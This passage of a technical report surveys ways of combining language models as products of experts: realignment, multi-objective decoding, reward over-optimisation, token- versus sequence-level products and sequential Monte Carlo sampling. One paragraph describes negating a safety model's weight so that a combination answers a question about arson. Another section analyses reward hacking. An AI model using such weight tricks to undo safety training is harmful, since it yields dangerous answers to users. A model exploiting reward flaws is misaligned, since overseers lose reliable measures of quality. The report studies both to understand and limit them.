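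Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find a promising penalty, then retraining once with that penalty to avoid running two models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the blended distribution.

The idea also works for images. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) blended two diffusion models at each denoising step. For λ between 0 and 1, the average preference score differed from that of retrained models by about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. Above 1, image quality fell and artefacts appeared. In *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) object that such methods drop terms from the calculation and that the effect is hard to measure. They propose a training objective for which the stepwise blend is exact.

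### Combining several preferences

Shi and colleagues propose multi-objective decoding, which applies the weighted product to models trained for different rewards. The weights sum to one, and the decoder picks the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling. The main alternative is averaging the models' parameters, which takes less compute to run but has no comparable justification. With three seven-billion-parameter models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding with equal weights achieved 12.8% more reward than parameter averaging. Retraining on the combined reward still did better at balancing harmlessness with humour.

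Shi and colleagues also combined three models that do not meet the assumptions. One had seven billion parameters and the other two had thirteen billion, so the three had no common reference model. The smaller model had also learned coding from examples instead of a reward. The table gives scores for general reasoning, school arithmetic and coding, where higher is better, and for toxic output, where lower is better.

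| Model or weights | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Coding | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 41.7 | 5 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| General feedback model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 45.1 | 0.58 |
| Weights 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |

The combination that favours the coding model scores higher than that model on all four measures, though it still scores lower on arithmetic than the other two models. A combination with nearly equal weights scores lower on coding than any of its member models. Finding good weights therefore requires testing, even when the user's priorities are clear.

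Weights can also be negative, which reverses a preference. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained on better answers with one trained on safer answers, and changed their weights from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4, respectively. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model enthusiastically answered a question about burning down a house. Anyone who can read the logits of a safety-trained model and a suitable second model can produce harmful answers this way without training an unsafe model.

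### Predicting what training would produce

If the identity holds well enough, we can use a product to predict the effect of training on a new reward before doing that training. *PoEM*, by Kimia Hamidieh, Giannis Daras and Antonio Torralba, tests this by training models on one reward each, composing them, and comparing the result with a model trained on the target reward. The user supplies only the target reward, and the method determines the weights.

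1. Sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and score them with the target reward.
2. For each answer and each trained model, calculate the log-ratio log πₖ(y) − log ref(y).
3. Subtract each prompt's average from the rewards and from the log-ratios, which removes the unknown log Z.
4. Fit the weights by linear regression, so that the weighted sum of log-ratios predicts the reward.
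5. Measure how much of the reward's variation the fit explains on prompts left out of the regression. This fraction is the coverage score.

About 100 prompts with four answers each gave nearly the same weights as the full set.

The researchers first tested combined rewards whose correct weights they knew because they had designed them. On competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, they trained one model for correct answers and another for short ones, and composed the two for three combinations of correctness and length. Compared with models trained on the combined rewards, the composed models were within 1.3 percentage points in accuracy and 15 tokens in average length. The best single model was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

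Other tests combined up to 16 rewards, including simple text measures such as readability and the scores of published reward models. The researchers scaled rewards so that the reference model scored 0 and the trained model scored 1. On that scale, compositions of models trained on reward models scored 0.78 to 1.08, and compositions for text measures scored 0.83 to 1.00 after an increase in strength.

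The increase was necessary because the training methods for the text measures discard the reward's scale, so each trained model moves about equally far from the reference model, whatever its reward. If k such changes are unrelated and equally large, they partly cancel, and their average is smaller than each one by a factor of √k. The average of four would be half as large as each change, so their combined strength would need to be doubled. The researchers estimated the correction from the overlap between the models' log-ratios, without further training.

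A composed model can earn the right reward while behaving differently from the trained model, so *PoEM* also compares their distributions. The last column below divides the trained model's KL divergence from the composed model by its KL divergence from the reference model. A value below 1 means the composed model is closer to the trained model than the reference model is.

| Training of the single-reward models | Combined rewards | Composition closer than reference | Median relative divergence |
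|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, text measures | 32 | 32 | 0.24 |
| DPO, text measures | 32 | 13 | 1.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, four reward models | 8 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |

The DPO models matched the target reward about as well as the others but usually ended up further from the trained model than the reference model was. In this experiment, DPO learned offline from answers written in advance, while reinforcement learning used answers the model wrote during training. The researchers suggest that offline training may explain the mismatch.

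A harder test used rewards that are not weighted sums of the old ones. The researchers left out each model in turn and predicted it from the rest, using only its reward. They classed a prediction as covered if its coverage score exceeded 0.3. In one group every score was lower than that, so they used the group's median as the cutoff. A prediction failed if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained model than the reference model was. Three of the 23 covered predictions failed, all with DPO models, compared with 15 of the 27 uncovered ones.

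The score works better for ranking rewards within a group than as a universal cutoff. In another group, coverage was near zero, yet the predictions recovered 56% to 83% of the gain because the reward models largely agreed with one another. Even covered predictions were only moderately accurate, and recovered a median of 55% to 69% of the gain in the three groups.

The success of these predictions suggests that training on different rewards often changes a model in similar ways. In a set of ten models trained on different reward models, the log-ratios of nine explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth's log-ratios, while nine of the rewards explained only 50% of the variation in the tenth reward. Such predictions could replace training on a reward that takes a lot of compute. Five models trained on small reward models predicted the result of training on a larger one from the same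 family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the prediction was closer to that result than a second training run was. A prediction from nine models trained on other developers' reward models recovered only 60% of the gain from training.

These experiments used only small language models, with 0.6 billion parameters, or 1.7 billion for tool calling. The training runs were short, and the prompts stayed the same while the rewards changed, so the results may not carry over to large models with long training.

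### Over-optimising a reward

A product gives more probability to whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates. In the following example, the reward model scores the first two kinds of answer correctly but badly overrates the third, which the reference model almost never produces.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
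| Ordinary | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.299 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | −1 |

Raising the strength has these effects:

| Strength 1/β | Probability of the exploit | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 1.57 | −0.15 |

As the strength increases, the score keeps rising, but true quality peaks near a strength of 3 and then collapses. This pattern is known as reward hacking. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as the strength increases. They describe hacking as inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to only rise, only fall, or fall and then rise.

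For this kind of product, the rate at which average quality changes with strength equals the covariance between the score and the true quality, measured on answers drawn at the current strength. It is therefore time to stop increasing the strength when higher-scoring answers in that sample no longer tend to be better. Measuring this on the reference model's answers can be misleading, because answers that exploit flaws in the score are rare there.

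Khalaf and colleagues looked for this pattern in best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Increasing n has a similar effect to increasing the strength. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They treated an established reward model as the true measure of quality, and used much smaller reward models trained on its judgements as the flawed scores. In some runs with 25% noise in the training labels, true quality rose and then fell as n grew.

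A softer version, which chooses among the n answers at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), avoided the fall with a tuned β. Where the flawed score conflicted with true quality from the start, the best strength was zero. The tuning procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both flawed and true-quality scores to find the stopping point. The true-quality scores could come, for instance, from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every answer.

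Coverage doesn't protect against exploits either, as *PoEM* acknowledges. Suppose one answer in 10,000 earns 5 points more than the composed models predict. A calibration set of 1,600 answers would miss it about 85% of the time. Yet at β = 0.5, the extra 5 points would multiply the answer's weight by exp(10), raising its share of the true optimum to about 69%. The composition would then look harmless even though training could produce a model that exploits the reward.

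Limiting the reward reduces the damage but can also remove useful information. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, address the opposite problem, a reward too weak to overcome the base model's bias. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. With β = 1, a reward of 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one raises the neutral answer to only 23%, while changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum, the best choice gives the maximum to every answer whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold differs between prompts and equals the resulting model's average true reward.

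In practice, the method uses a smoothed threshold. In one test with Qwen3-8B, the base model's average reward was 2.95, and ordinary steering with the reward raised it to 3.10. Simply capping the reward gave 2.96, because the cap erased differences between good answers, while the smoothed threshold reached 3.37. GPT-4 rated the smoothed threshold's answers better than or tied with those from ordinary steering in about 67% of comparisons. The theory assumes the learned reward is the user's true preference, so thresholding can't correct a reward model that scores an exploit above the threshold.

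Adding rewards helps only if they correct for each other's errors. As with any soft AND, a high score on one preference can make up for a low score on another. One of the MATH combinations in *PoEM* weighted correctness at 0.2 and length at 0.8. The length reward was 1 for answers of up to 433 tokens and fell to 0 at 866, so a wrong answer of 400 tokens earned 0.8 and a correct one of 900 tokens earned 0.2. The product reproduces this trade-off because it targets the same optimum as training. Changing the weights only alters how much of one reward is needed to offset a loss in another.

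## Why does multiplying token by token miss the product over whole texts?

A sequence-level product multiplies the experts' scores for complete texts and rescales once, whereas a token-level product multiplies their next-token probabilities and rescales before choosing each token. Rescaling at every token discards information about how well the experts' predictions agree after a particular opening, so the two products usually give different distributions.

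### Dividing by a different number for every text

For two language models p₁ and p₂, the sequence-level product is

p_seq(x) = p₁(x) · p₂(x) / Z

The token-level product gives token v, after an unfinished text s, the probability

p_tok(v | s) = p₁(v | s) · p₂(v | s) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerator over all possible next tokens. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text gives

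p_tok(x) = p₁(x) · p₂(x) / [Z(start) · Z(x₁) · Z(x₁x₂) · …]

Both products give a text the same numerator, but the sequence-level product divides it by the same Z for every text, while the token-level product divides it by Z(s) for each prefix s of that text. Z(s) is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the two models after s are the same. It is small where the models rarely match, so dividing by it favours texts that pass through those points.

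Suppose two models write texts of two tokens. Both start with "a" or "b" with probability 0.5 each. After "a", model 1 gives "c" probability 0.9 and "d" probability 0.1, and model 2 gives the reverse. After "b", both give "c" 0.9 and "d" 0.1.

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Multiplied | Sequence-level | Token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| a d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
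| b c | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.81 | 0.494 |
| b d | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The sequence-level product starts with "a" 18% of the time, while the token-level product does so half the time. The models assign the same probabilities to the first token, so those probabilities don't reflect the conflict after "a". At the next token, the token-level product divides by Z(s), which is 0.18 after "a" and 0.82 after "b", and this division removes the low match rate after "a" from the result.

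The matching procedure from the start of the report shows the difference. To sample from the sequence-level product, both models generate a whole text and start over unless the texts are identical. A mismatch at the second token therefore discards the first token too, so openings that lead to mismatches become rare. In the token-level version, the models redraw only the current token until they match, so a later mismatch never discards the opening.

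The gap can grow quickly with length. If the pattern in the example continued for ten tokens after the first choice, about one in 3.8 million texts sampled from the sequence-level product would start with "a", compared with half of those sampled from the token-level product.

Z(s) is also low when the models agree but many next words are about equally likely. If two identical models spread their probability evenly over 100 words, words drawn independently from each match only 1% of the time, so a plain product over whole texts favours predictable wording as well as agreement. At a strength of ½ for each model, identical predictions give a Z(s) of exactly one, and only disagreement lowers it. The sequence-level product in the example then starts with "a" 37.5% of the time, still well short of half.

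### Masking has the same flaw

A rule behaves like a graded expert here. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the base model writes three binary digits at random and the rule requires exactly one 1. Three of the eight strings pass, and they were equally likely before, so each should now have probability 1/3.

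Masking allows both digits at the first position, because either can still lead to a valid string. Half the texts therefore start with 1, and the mask forces them to become 100. The other half start with 0 and split evenly between 010 and 001, so 100 has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. With ten digits, masking would still put the 1 in the first position half the time, although the correct share is one in ten.

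The base model in that example has no preferences that masking could distort. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) constructs one that does. The only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The base model starts with "a" 60% of the time and then stops with probability 0.1, so it writes exactly "a" 6% of the time. It starts with "b" 40% of the time but then continues with "a" only 1% of the time, so it writes "ba" 0.4% of the time. The sequence-level product keeps this ratio of 15 to 1 and gives "ba" a probability of 0.0625. Masking gives it 0.4, because the mask allows only "a" after "b" and so raises the probability of that step from 0.01 to 1.

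Keeping such ratios preserves the base model's knowledge. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical base model that gives a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times the probability of one saying Africa. If both sentences obey the rule, the sequence-level product keeps that ratio, but masking does not guarantee it.

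Kim and colleagues also consider a rule that bans the word "malaria". The sequence-level product makes openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, because they usually lead to the banned word. Masking leaves that opening as likely as before, then forces the model to finish it another way. A rule that requires a certain word causes a different distortion. A decoder can enforce it by blocking the end token until the word appears, but nothing steers the earlier text towards a subject where the word would fit. Kim and colleagues expected such texts to run too long, and a simple experiment confirmed that this method approximates the sequence-level product poorly.

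### The exact correction

Multiplying token by token leaves out the look-ahead value V(s) from the earlier discussion of classifiers. For an unfinished text s, V(s) is the experts' average score over the base model's completions of s. If the expert is a rule, V(s) is the probability that a completion drawn from the base model obeys it. Before the first token, V equals Z, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) writes as the experts' average score over all texts, weighted by their probability under the base model.

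To find the probability that a text from the sequence-level product begins with s, we add up base(x) times the experts' score over all texts x that begin with s, and divide by Z. The sum equals base(s) · V(s). Doing the same for s followed by the token v, and dividing the second result by the first, gives

p_seq(v | s) = base(v | s) · V(sv) / V(s)

Z cancels, so the correct next-token probability is the base model's probability times the look-ahead value after the token, divided by the look-ahead value before it. These probabilities sum to one because V(s) is the average of V(sv) over the base model's next tokens. This reweighting is a Doob h-transform.

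For the three-digit strings, V is 3/8 at the start, 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1. The first digit should therefore be 0 with probability 1/2 · (1/2)/(3/8) = 2/3, and 1 with probability 1/3. After a 0, V is 1/2 whichever digit comes next, so the 2/3 splits evenly between the two strings that start with 0, and all three strings get probability 1/3.

The same formula gives the correct result for the example with two models if we treat model 1 as the base model and model 2 as the expert. V is 0.25 at the start, 0.09 after "a" and 0.41 after "b", so the probability of "a" is 0.5 · 0.09/0.25 = 0.18.

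Masking in effect replaces every look-ahead value above zero with one. But FUDGE's classifier estimates V directly, so its next-token rule would be exact with a single attribute and a perfect classifier. The rule in *PoEM* would also be exact with a single trained model at strength one, because it returns that model, whose next-token probabilities already reflect how its texts tend to end. When several such experts are combined, the product of their separate look-ahead values can differ from the actual chance of getting all the attributes together, as it did for the draft email earlier.

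### When the two products agree, and how far apart they can be

For two language models, the sequence-level product can also be written as

p_seq(v | s) ∝ p₁(v | s) · p₂(v | s) · M(sv)

where M(sv) is the chance that independent completions of sv by the two models would match. The two products therefore coincide exactly when, at every point, M is the same for all the tokens that both models allow. For masks, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, state the corresponding condition: masking is exact if and only if all the valid next tokens have the same look-ahead value.

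Answers of a single token always meet this condition. So does a rule that fixes only the opening of a text, because the model can start from that opening and continue as usual. The condition also holds if every expert's prediction for a position ignores the tokens at the other positions. *Evidence-Aligned Local Composition of Discrete Experts for Sequence Restoration* (2026) recovers this case from its sequence-level formula. That paper combines models whose prediction for each position depends on the tokens on both sides, and a position-by-position product of such predictions may not correspond to any distribution over whole sequences. In left-to-right decoding, the token-level product is always a proper distribution, though not generally the intended one.

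The discrepancy can appear even with a single model if its probabilities are raised to a power other than one. Suppose a model starts with "a" or "b" equally often, continues "a" with either of two equally likely tokens, and always continues "b" with the same token. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities of whole texts gives "a" a one in three chance of coming first. Doing the same token by token, as sampling at temperature one half does, leaves that chance at one in two.

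When the condition fails, the size of the error depends on how unevenly the look-ahead value varies. Nie and colleagues show that at each step

KL(correct‖masked) = average of log(V(sv) / V̄)

where the average runs over next tokens v drawn from the correct distribution, and V̄ is the mean look-ahead value of tokens drawn with the mask. For the first of the three binary digits this comes to 0.057.

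Nie and colleagues measured the gap over whole texts with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. In the three-digit example it is 1/6. Nie and colleagues chose rules with so few valid strings that they could calculate the correct distribution exactly.

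- For JSON rules with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance under the model Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.
- For balanced brackets, up to 16 symbols long and nested at most three deep, it was 0.996 under the same model.
- With a toy language model, the distance for the brackets was 0.42. Masking produced strings that averaged 5.9 symbols, compared with 2.8 under the correct distribution, and nested them more deeply.

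The 0.996 figure is extreme partly because Qwen3-8B, without the constraint, would write a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts. Strings of bare brackets are also an artificial test. The JSON rules are closer to real use, but real tool requests usually have free-text fields and far more than 24 valid forms. The gap was small for simple, permissive patterns.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, does not correct this error. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them so that the output follows the large model's distribution. If a mask has altered that distribution, the output follows the altered one. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, Nie and colleagues found that the samples stayed within 0.007 of the masked distribution, however far that was from the correct one.

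### A physicist who is also an author

Chan and colleagues compared the two products on real text by giving GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". A product of the two should favour people who are both physicists and authors. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial texts at each step, to find 200 completions that ended in a full stop and scored well under the token-level product. They then calculated each completion's probability under both products. For the sequence-level product, they rescaled over only these 200 completions because summing over all texts is infeasible. Rescaling this way shifts every log probability by the same constant, so it doesn't affect a correlation.

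They also scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is", which states the combination outright. The sequence-level product correlated with these scores at 0.958, and the token-level product at 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Compared with the sequence-level product, the token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan."

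Chan and colleagues explain that the token-level product rewards words that are likely under both prompts at the moment of choosing, such as "a" or "my", whether or not the whole completion is likely under both. The extra probability comes from dividing by Z(s), the probability that next words sampled separately under the two prompts match. After "Carl", "Sagan" is the obvious next word under both prompts, so matches are common and the division changes little. After "a", many words could follow and the likely ones differ between the prompts, so matches are rare and the division gives a large boost. If the match rates were, say, 90% and 5%, the division alone would favour "a" over "Carl" by a factor of 18.

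The experiment illustrates the mechanism well but can't show how much it matters in general, because it uses one pair of prompts, very short completions and a small model from 2019. The search also picked completions for their high token-level scores, which narrows the range of those scores and may have lowered the token-level correlation. The combined prompt is an imperfect standard too, since it reflects how GPT-2 responds to the phrase "physicist and author". Completions that are plausible after one "My favorite" prompt also tend to be plausible after another, which could raise the sequence-level correlation. The experiment doesn't test whether a closer match to the sequence-level product improves accuracy on practical tasks, a question discussed later.

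### Why nobody can simply compute the correction

The look-ahead value is an average over every possible continuation. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) multiplied a language model by a score for the whole text. Its experiments used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so Z was a sum of about 10¹⁸⁸ terms. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that even the probability that a text ends in the word "love" involves a sum of this kind.

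A huge sum can be easy to compute if many of its terms are the same. For the binary strings, the look-ahead value depends only on how many digits remain and whether a 1 has appeared. With k digits left, it is k/2ᵏ if no 1 has appeared and 1/2ᵏ if one has, so a short table replaces the sum. This technique, dynamic programming, works whenever the base model and the rule can each summarize the text so far as one of a limited number of states. Older models such as n-gram and hidden Markov models meet that requirement, and so do rules that compile to a finite automaton. But the next-token probabilities of a modern language model can depend on every earlier token, so two different openings can rarely share an entry in the table.

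*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that no general shortcut avoids this, even for the rule "exactly L tokens long". Computing Z for that rule is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof builds a language model around such a formula.

1. The model writes m random binary digits, one for each of the formula's m true-or-false variables.
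2. It checks whether these values make the formula true.
3. If they do, it ends the text immediately. If not, it writes one more token first.

The probability that the text ends right after the digits is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. For the formula "v₁ or v₂", three of the four settings are solutions, so the probability is 3/4. Anyone who could compute Z exactly for every model of this kind could therefore count the solutions of any formula.

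The difficulty in this proof comes entirely from the model, since the rule is trivial. Nie and colleagues prove that the rule can also make the look-ahead value hard to compute. If the rule is a context-free grammar, which describes nested structures, the computation is #P-hard even when the base model draws every token independently. With uniform draws, the look-ahead values reveal how many strings of a given length the grammar allows, and counting those strings is known to be #P-hard. This result relies on grammars that can derive the same string in several ways. If the grammar is unambiguous and the base model is this simple, dynamic programming can do the counting.

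Training a new model to reproduce the sequence-level product doesn't avoid the problem either. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some base model and easily checked rule, no efficient next-token model can match the product. They assume P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions can't be solved efficiently. In the proof, the base model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the rule accepts the text if the solution is correct. Every text in the product therefore begins with a solvable puzzle. A next-token model of the product would give solvable puzzles positive probability and unsolvable ones zero, so anyone could use it to check whether a puzzle has a solution.

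Sometimes the obstacle is the order in which the text is written. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program that writes the whole document at once can easily choose two primes and multiply them. A model that writes from left to right has to state the number first and then factor it. If factoring is hard, every efficient next-token model is at a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the correct distribution once the numbers are long enough. This distribution is a sequence-level product of a base model that writes three random numbers and a rule that checks whether the last two are primes whose product is the first.

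The factoring example rules out even a rough approximation, while the other results concern exact answers only. All of them rely on puzzles built into the model or the rule, which ordinary requests don't contain, so they don't show that a particular language model with a typical JSON format is hard to handle. If a rule allows only a few texts, as in the earlier example of an object whose value is true or false, a program can score each one with the base model and add the scores to get Z. A line of exactly twelve syllables, or a gap to fill before a fixed ending, allows far too many texts for that, so decoders have to estimate the look-ahead value or correct for its absence by drawing several samples.

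## How can text be sampled from the sequence-level product?

If the expert is a pass-or-fail rule, the simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws complete texts from the base model and keeps the first one that passes. This samples exactly from the product and takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the share of the base model's texts that pass. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write test scripts for the database program SQLite in a format fixed by a grammar. Only 2 of 500 scripts passed, so rejection sampling would take about 250 attempts per valid script.

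Rejection sampling also works for a graded expert if its score has a known upper bound M. The sampler accepts each text x with probability f(x)/M and needs M/Z attempts on average. If the expert is a second language model, M can be set to 1, but Z is then the probability that the two models independently generate the same text, which makes the method impractical for long texts.

### Weighting drafts instead of discarding them

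Masking wastes no drafts, since every text it finishes obeys the rule, but it produces those texts in the wrong proportions. Importance sampling corrects the proportions afterwards. Each finished draft gets a weight, which is its unscaled probability under the product divided by the probability with which the decoder wrote it:

w(x) = base(x) · f(x) / masked(x) = L(start) · L(x₁) · L(x₁x₂) · …

Here L(s) is the total probability that the base model gives to the valid next tokens after s. The decoder has to compute this sum at every step to rescale those tokens' probabilities, but ordinary masking then discards it. When L(s) is small, the mask has removed most of the base model's probability at that step, so the draft's weight falls. For a product of two language models, Z(s) replaces L(s).

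The weights repair the earlier example of three binary digits with exactly one 1.

| Text | Probability with masking | Sums L(s) along the way | Weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 010 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 001 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

In practice, the program generates several drafts and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. With one draft, this is the same as masking, and 100 comes up half the time. The probability of 100 falls to 0.42 with two drafts and 0.35 with ten. It approaches the correct 1/3 as the number of drafts grows, so the method is exact only in the limit. The drafts' average weight estimates Z, which is 3/8 here.

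Loula and colleagues point out that the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the product from the masked distribution. A divergence of 10 would require roughly exp(10), or 22,000, drafts.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling applies its weights only after the drafts are complete, so a draft that goes wrong at its second token takes as much computation to write as a good one. Sequential Monte Carlo applies weights while the drafts are being written. It starts with several empty drafts of weight 1 and repeats three steps until every draft has ended.

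1. Extend: add one token to each unfinished draft, drawn from the masked distribution.
2. Reweight: multiply each extended draft's weight by L(s), where s is the draft before the new token.
3. Resample: draw a new set of drafts from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to weight. Heavy drafts tend to be copied and light ones tend to disappear. Every draft in the new set gets the average of the old weights.

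The table shows one possible run with four drafts. The rule is again "exactly one 1", now with four digits, and the base model picks each digit at random. Each of the four valid strings should have probability 1/4, but masking produces 1000 half the time.

| Step | Drafts after extending | Weights | Drafts after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 00, 01 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 10, 00, 00, 01 |
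| 3 | 100, 000, 001, 010 | 0.375, 0.75, 0.75, 0.375 | 000, 001, 001, 010 |
| 4 | 0001, 0010, 0010, 0100 | 0.28 each | no change needed |

After a 1, only 0 is valid, so drafts that start with 1 lose half their weight at every further step. One of them disappears in step 2 and the other in step 3. In other runs one would survive, and with enough drafts the string 1000 would make up about a quarter of them, which is its correct share. The average weight at the end, 0.28, estimates Z, whose true value is 0.25.

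The run also shows a drawback of resampling. Two of the four final drafts are identical because they descend from the same copy. Loula and colleagues limit this by resampling only when the weights have become very uneven. They measure this with the effective number of drafts, (Σw)²/Σw², and might resample when it falls below a third of the actual number. In step 2 it is still 3.6 out of 4, so a practical program would not have resampled there.

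### Cheap and costly experts

A grammar is cheap enough to check against the whole vocabulary at every step, so it can shape the extend step. Running code is not. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the decoder would have to run 50,000 programs to choose one token. Loula and colleagues move such costly experts to the reweight step, where each one runs once per draft. The weight is then multiplied by

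f(draft with the new token) / f(draft without it)

Over a whole text, these ratios cancel to leave the score of the finished text. The scores of unfinished drafts therefore affect which drafts survive, but they don't change the distribution that the method approaches as the number of drafts grows. A program can score unfinished drafts in any convenient way, as long as a draft that scores zero would still score zero however the text continued. A half-typed line of Python would break this rule, because it causes an error now but may run once complete. The Python expert therefore cuts off the incomplete statement and runs only the code before it.

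Experts that take a lot of compute also don't have to run after every token. For Python, the extend step continues each draft to the end of a line, so the program compares drafts that have all just finished a line.

### Results on plans, molecules, code and queries

Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks.

| Task | Base model | Cheap expert | Costly expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
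| Stating the goal of a plan in a formal language | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Grammar of the language | Simulate the plan and compare the outcome with the stated goal | Share correct |
| Writing drug-like molecules | Llama, 8 billion | Grammar of SMILES, a text notation for molecules | Check whether the unfinished molecule is valid so far | Drug-likeness from 0 to 1 |
| Data science in Python | Llama, 70 billion | None | Run the finished statements on a test case and check for errors | Share passing the tests |
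| Turning questions into SQL queries | Llama, 8 billion | SQL grammar | Check that each column belongs to a table in the query | Share returning the right result |

The experiments compared seven methods, which add different combinations of the components. Every method that combines several drafts used ten. Some results are missing for data science because that task had no grammar.

| Method | Plan goals | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
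|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking, weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, weights, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking, costly expert | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, costly expert, weights | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Full method | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Correcting the weights helped only modestly, raising scores by 0.04 on both molecules and SQL and making no significant difference on plan goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort formal languages less than ordinary prose. The experts that take more compute helped more, raising masking's scores by about 0.20 on both plan goals and molecules, though only 0.02 on SQL. Resampling added another 0.16 on plan goals, 0.17 on molecules and 0.06 on data science, but nothing on SQL.

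The contributions are not additive. On plan goals, resampling with the grammar alone scored 0.401, close to the full method, without simulating any plans. But with a 1-billion-parameter base model, the same combination scored 0.052, compared with 0.125 for the full method.

Weights and resampling bring the samples closer to a given product, whereas a compute-intensive expert changes the product by adding information about what a good answer looks like. In data science, this information comes from running drafts on a test case, so it helps only users who have one.

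There is some evidence that sampling closer to the product itself improves accuracy. Loula and colleagues estimated how far each method's output was from the product on one representative problem per task. Without the weight correction, the output was significantly further away on all four tasks. They also measured the correlation between an answer's weight and its score. For plan goals, it was 0.14 with the grammar and weights alone and 0.79 with the full method. For SQL, where accuracy changed little, it was 0.81 in both cases. One problem per task is a small sample, and the rise in correlation is partly due to the experts that take more computation, which only the full method includes.

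The compute-heavy experts rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, and resampling added almost no time. These figures don't include the computation needed to generate ten drafts instead of one, which is the main overhead compared with masking. Resampling uses those drafts efficiently. On three tasks, the full method did at least as well with five drafts as importance sampling did with fifty, and on plan goals it did better with ten than importance sampling did with fifty.

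Extra drafts can sometimes replace a larger model. The 1-billion-parameter model with the full method beat the 8-billion-parameter model with masking on plan goals and on molecules, where it scored 0.517 against 0.189. On SQL it scored lower, 0.348 against 0.559.

### Learned look-ahead

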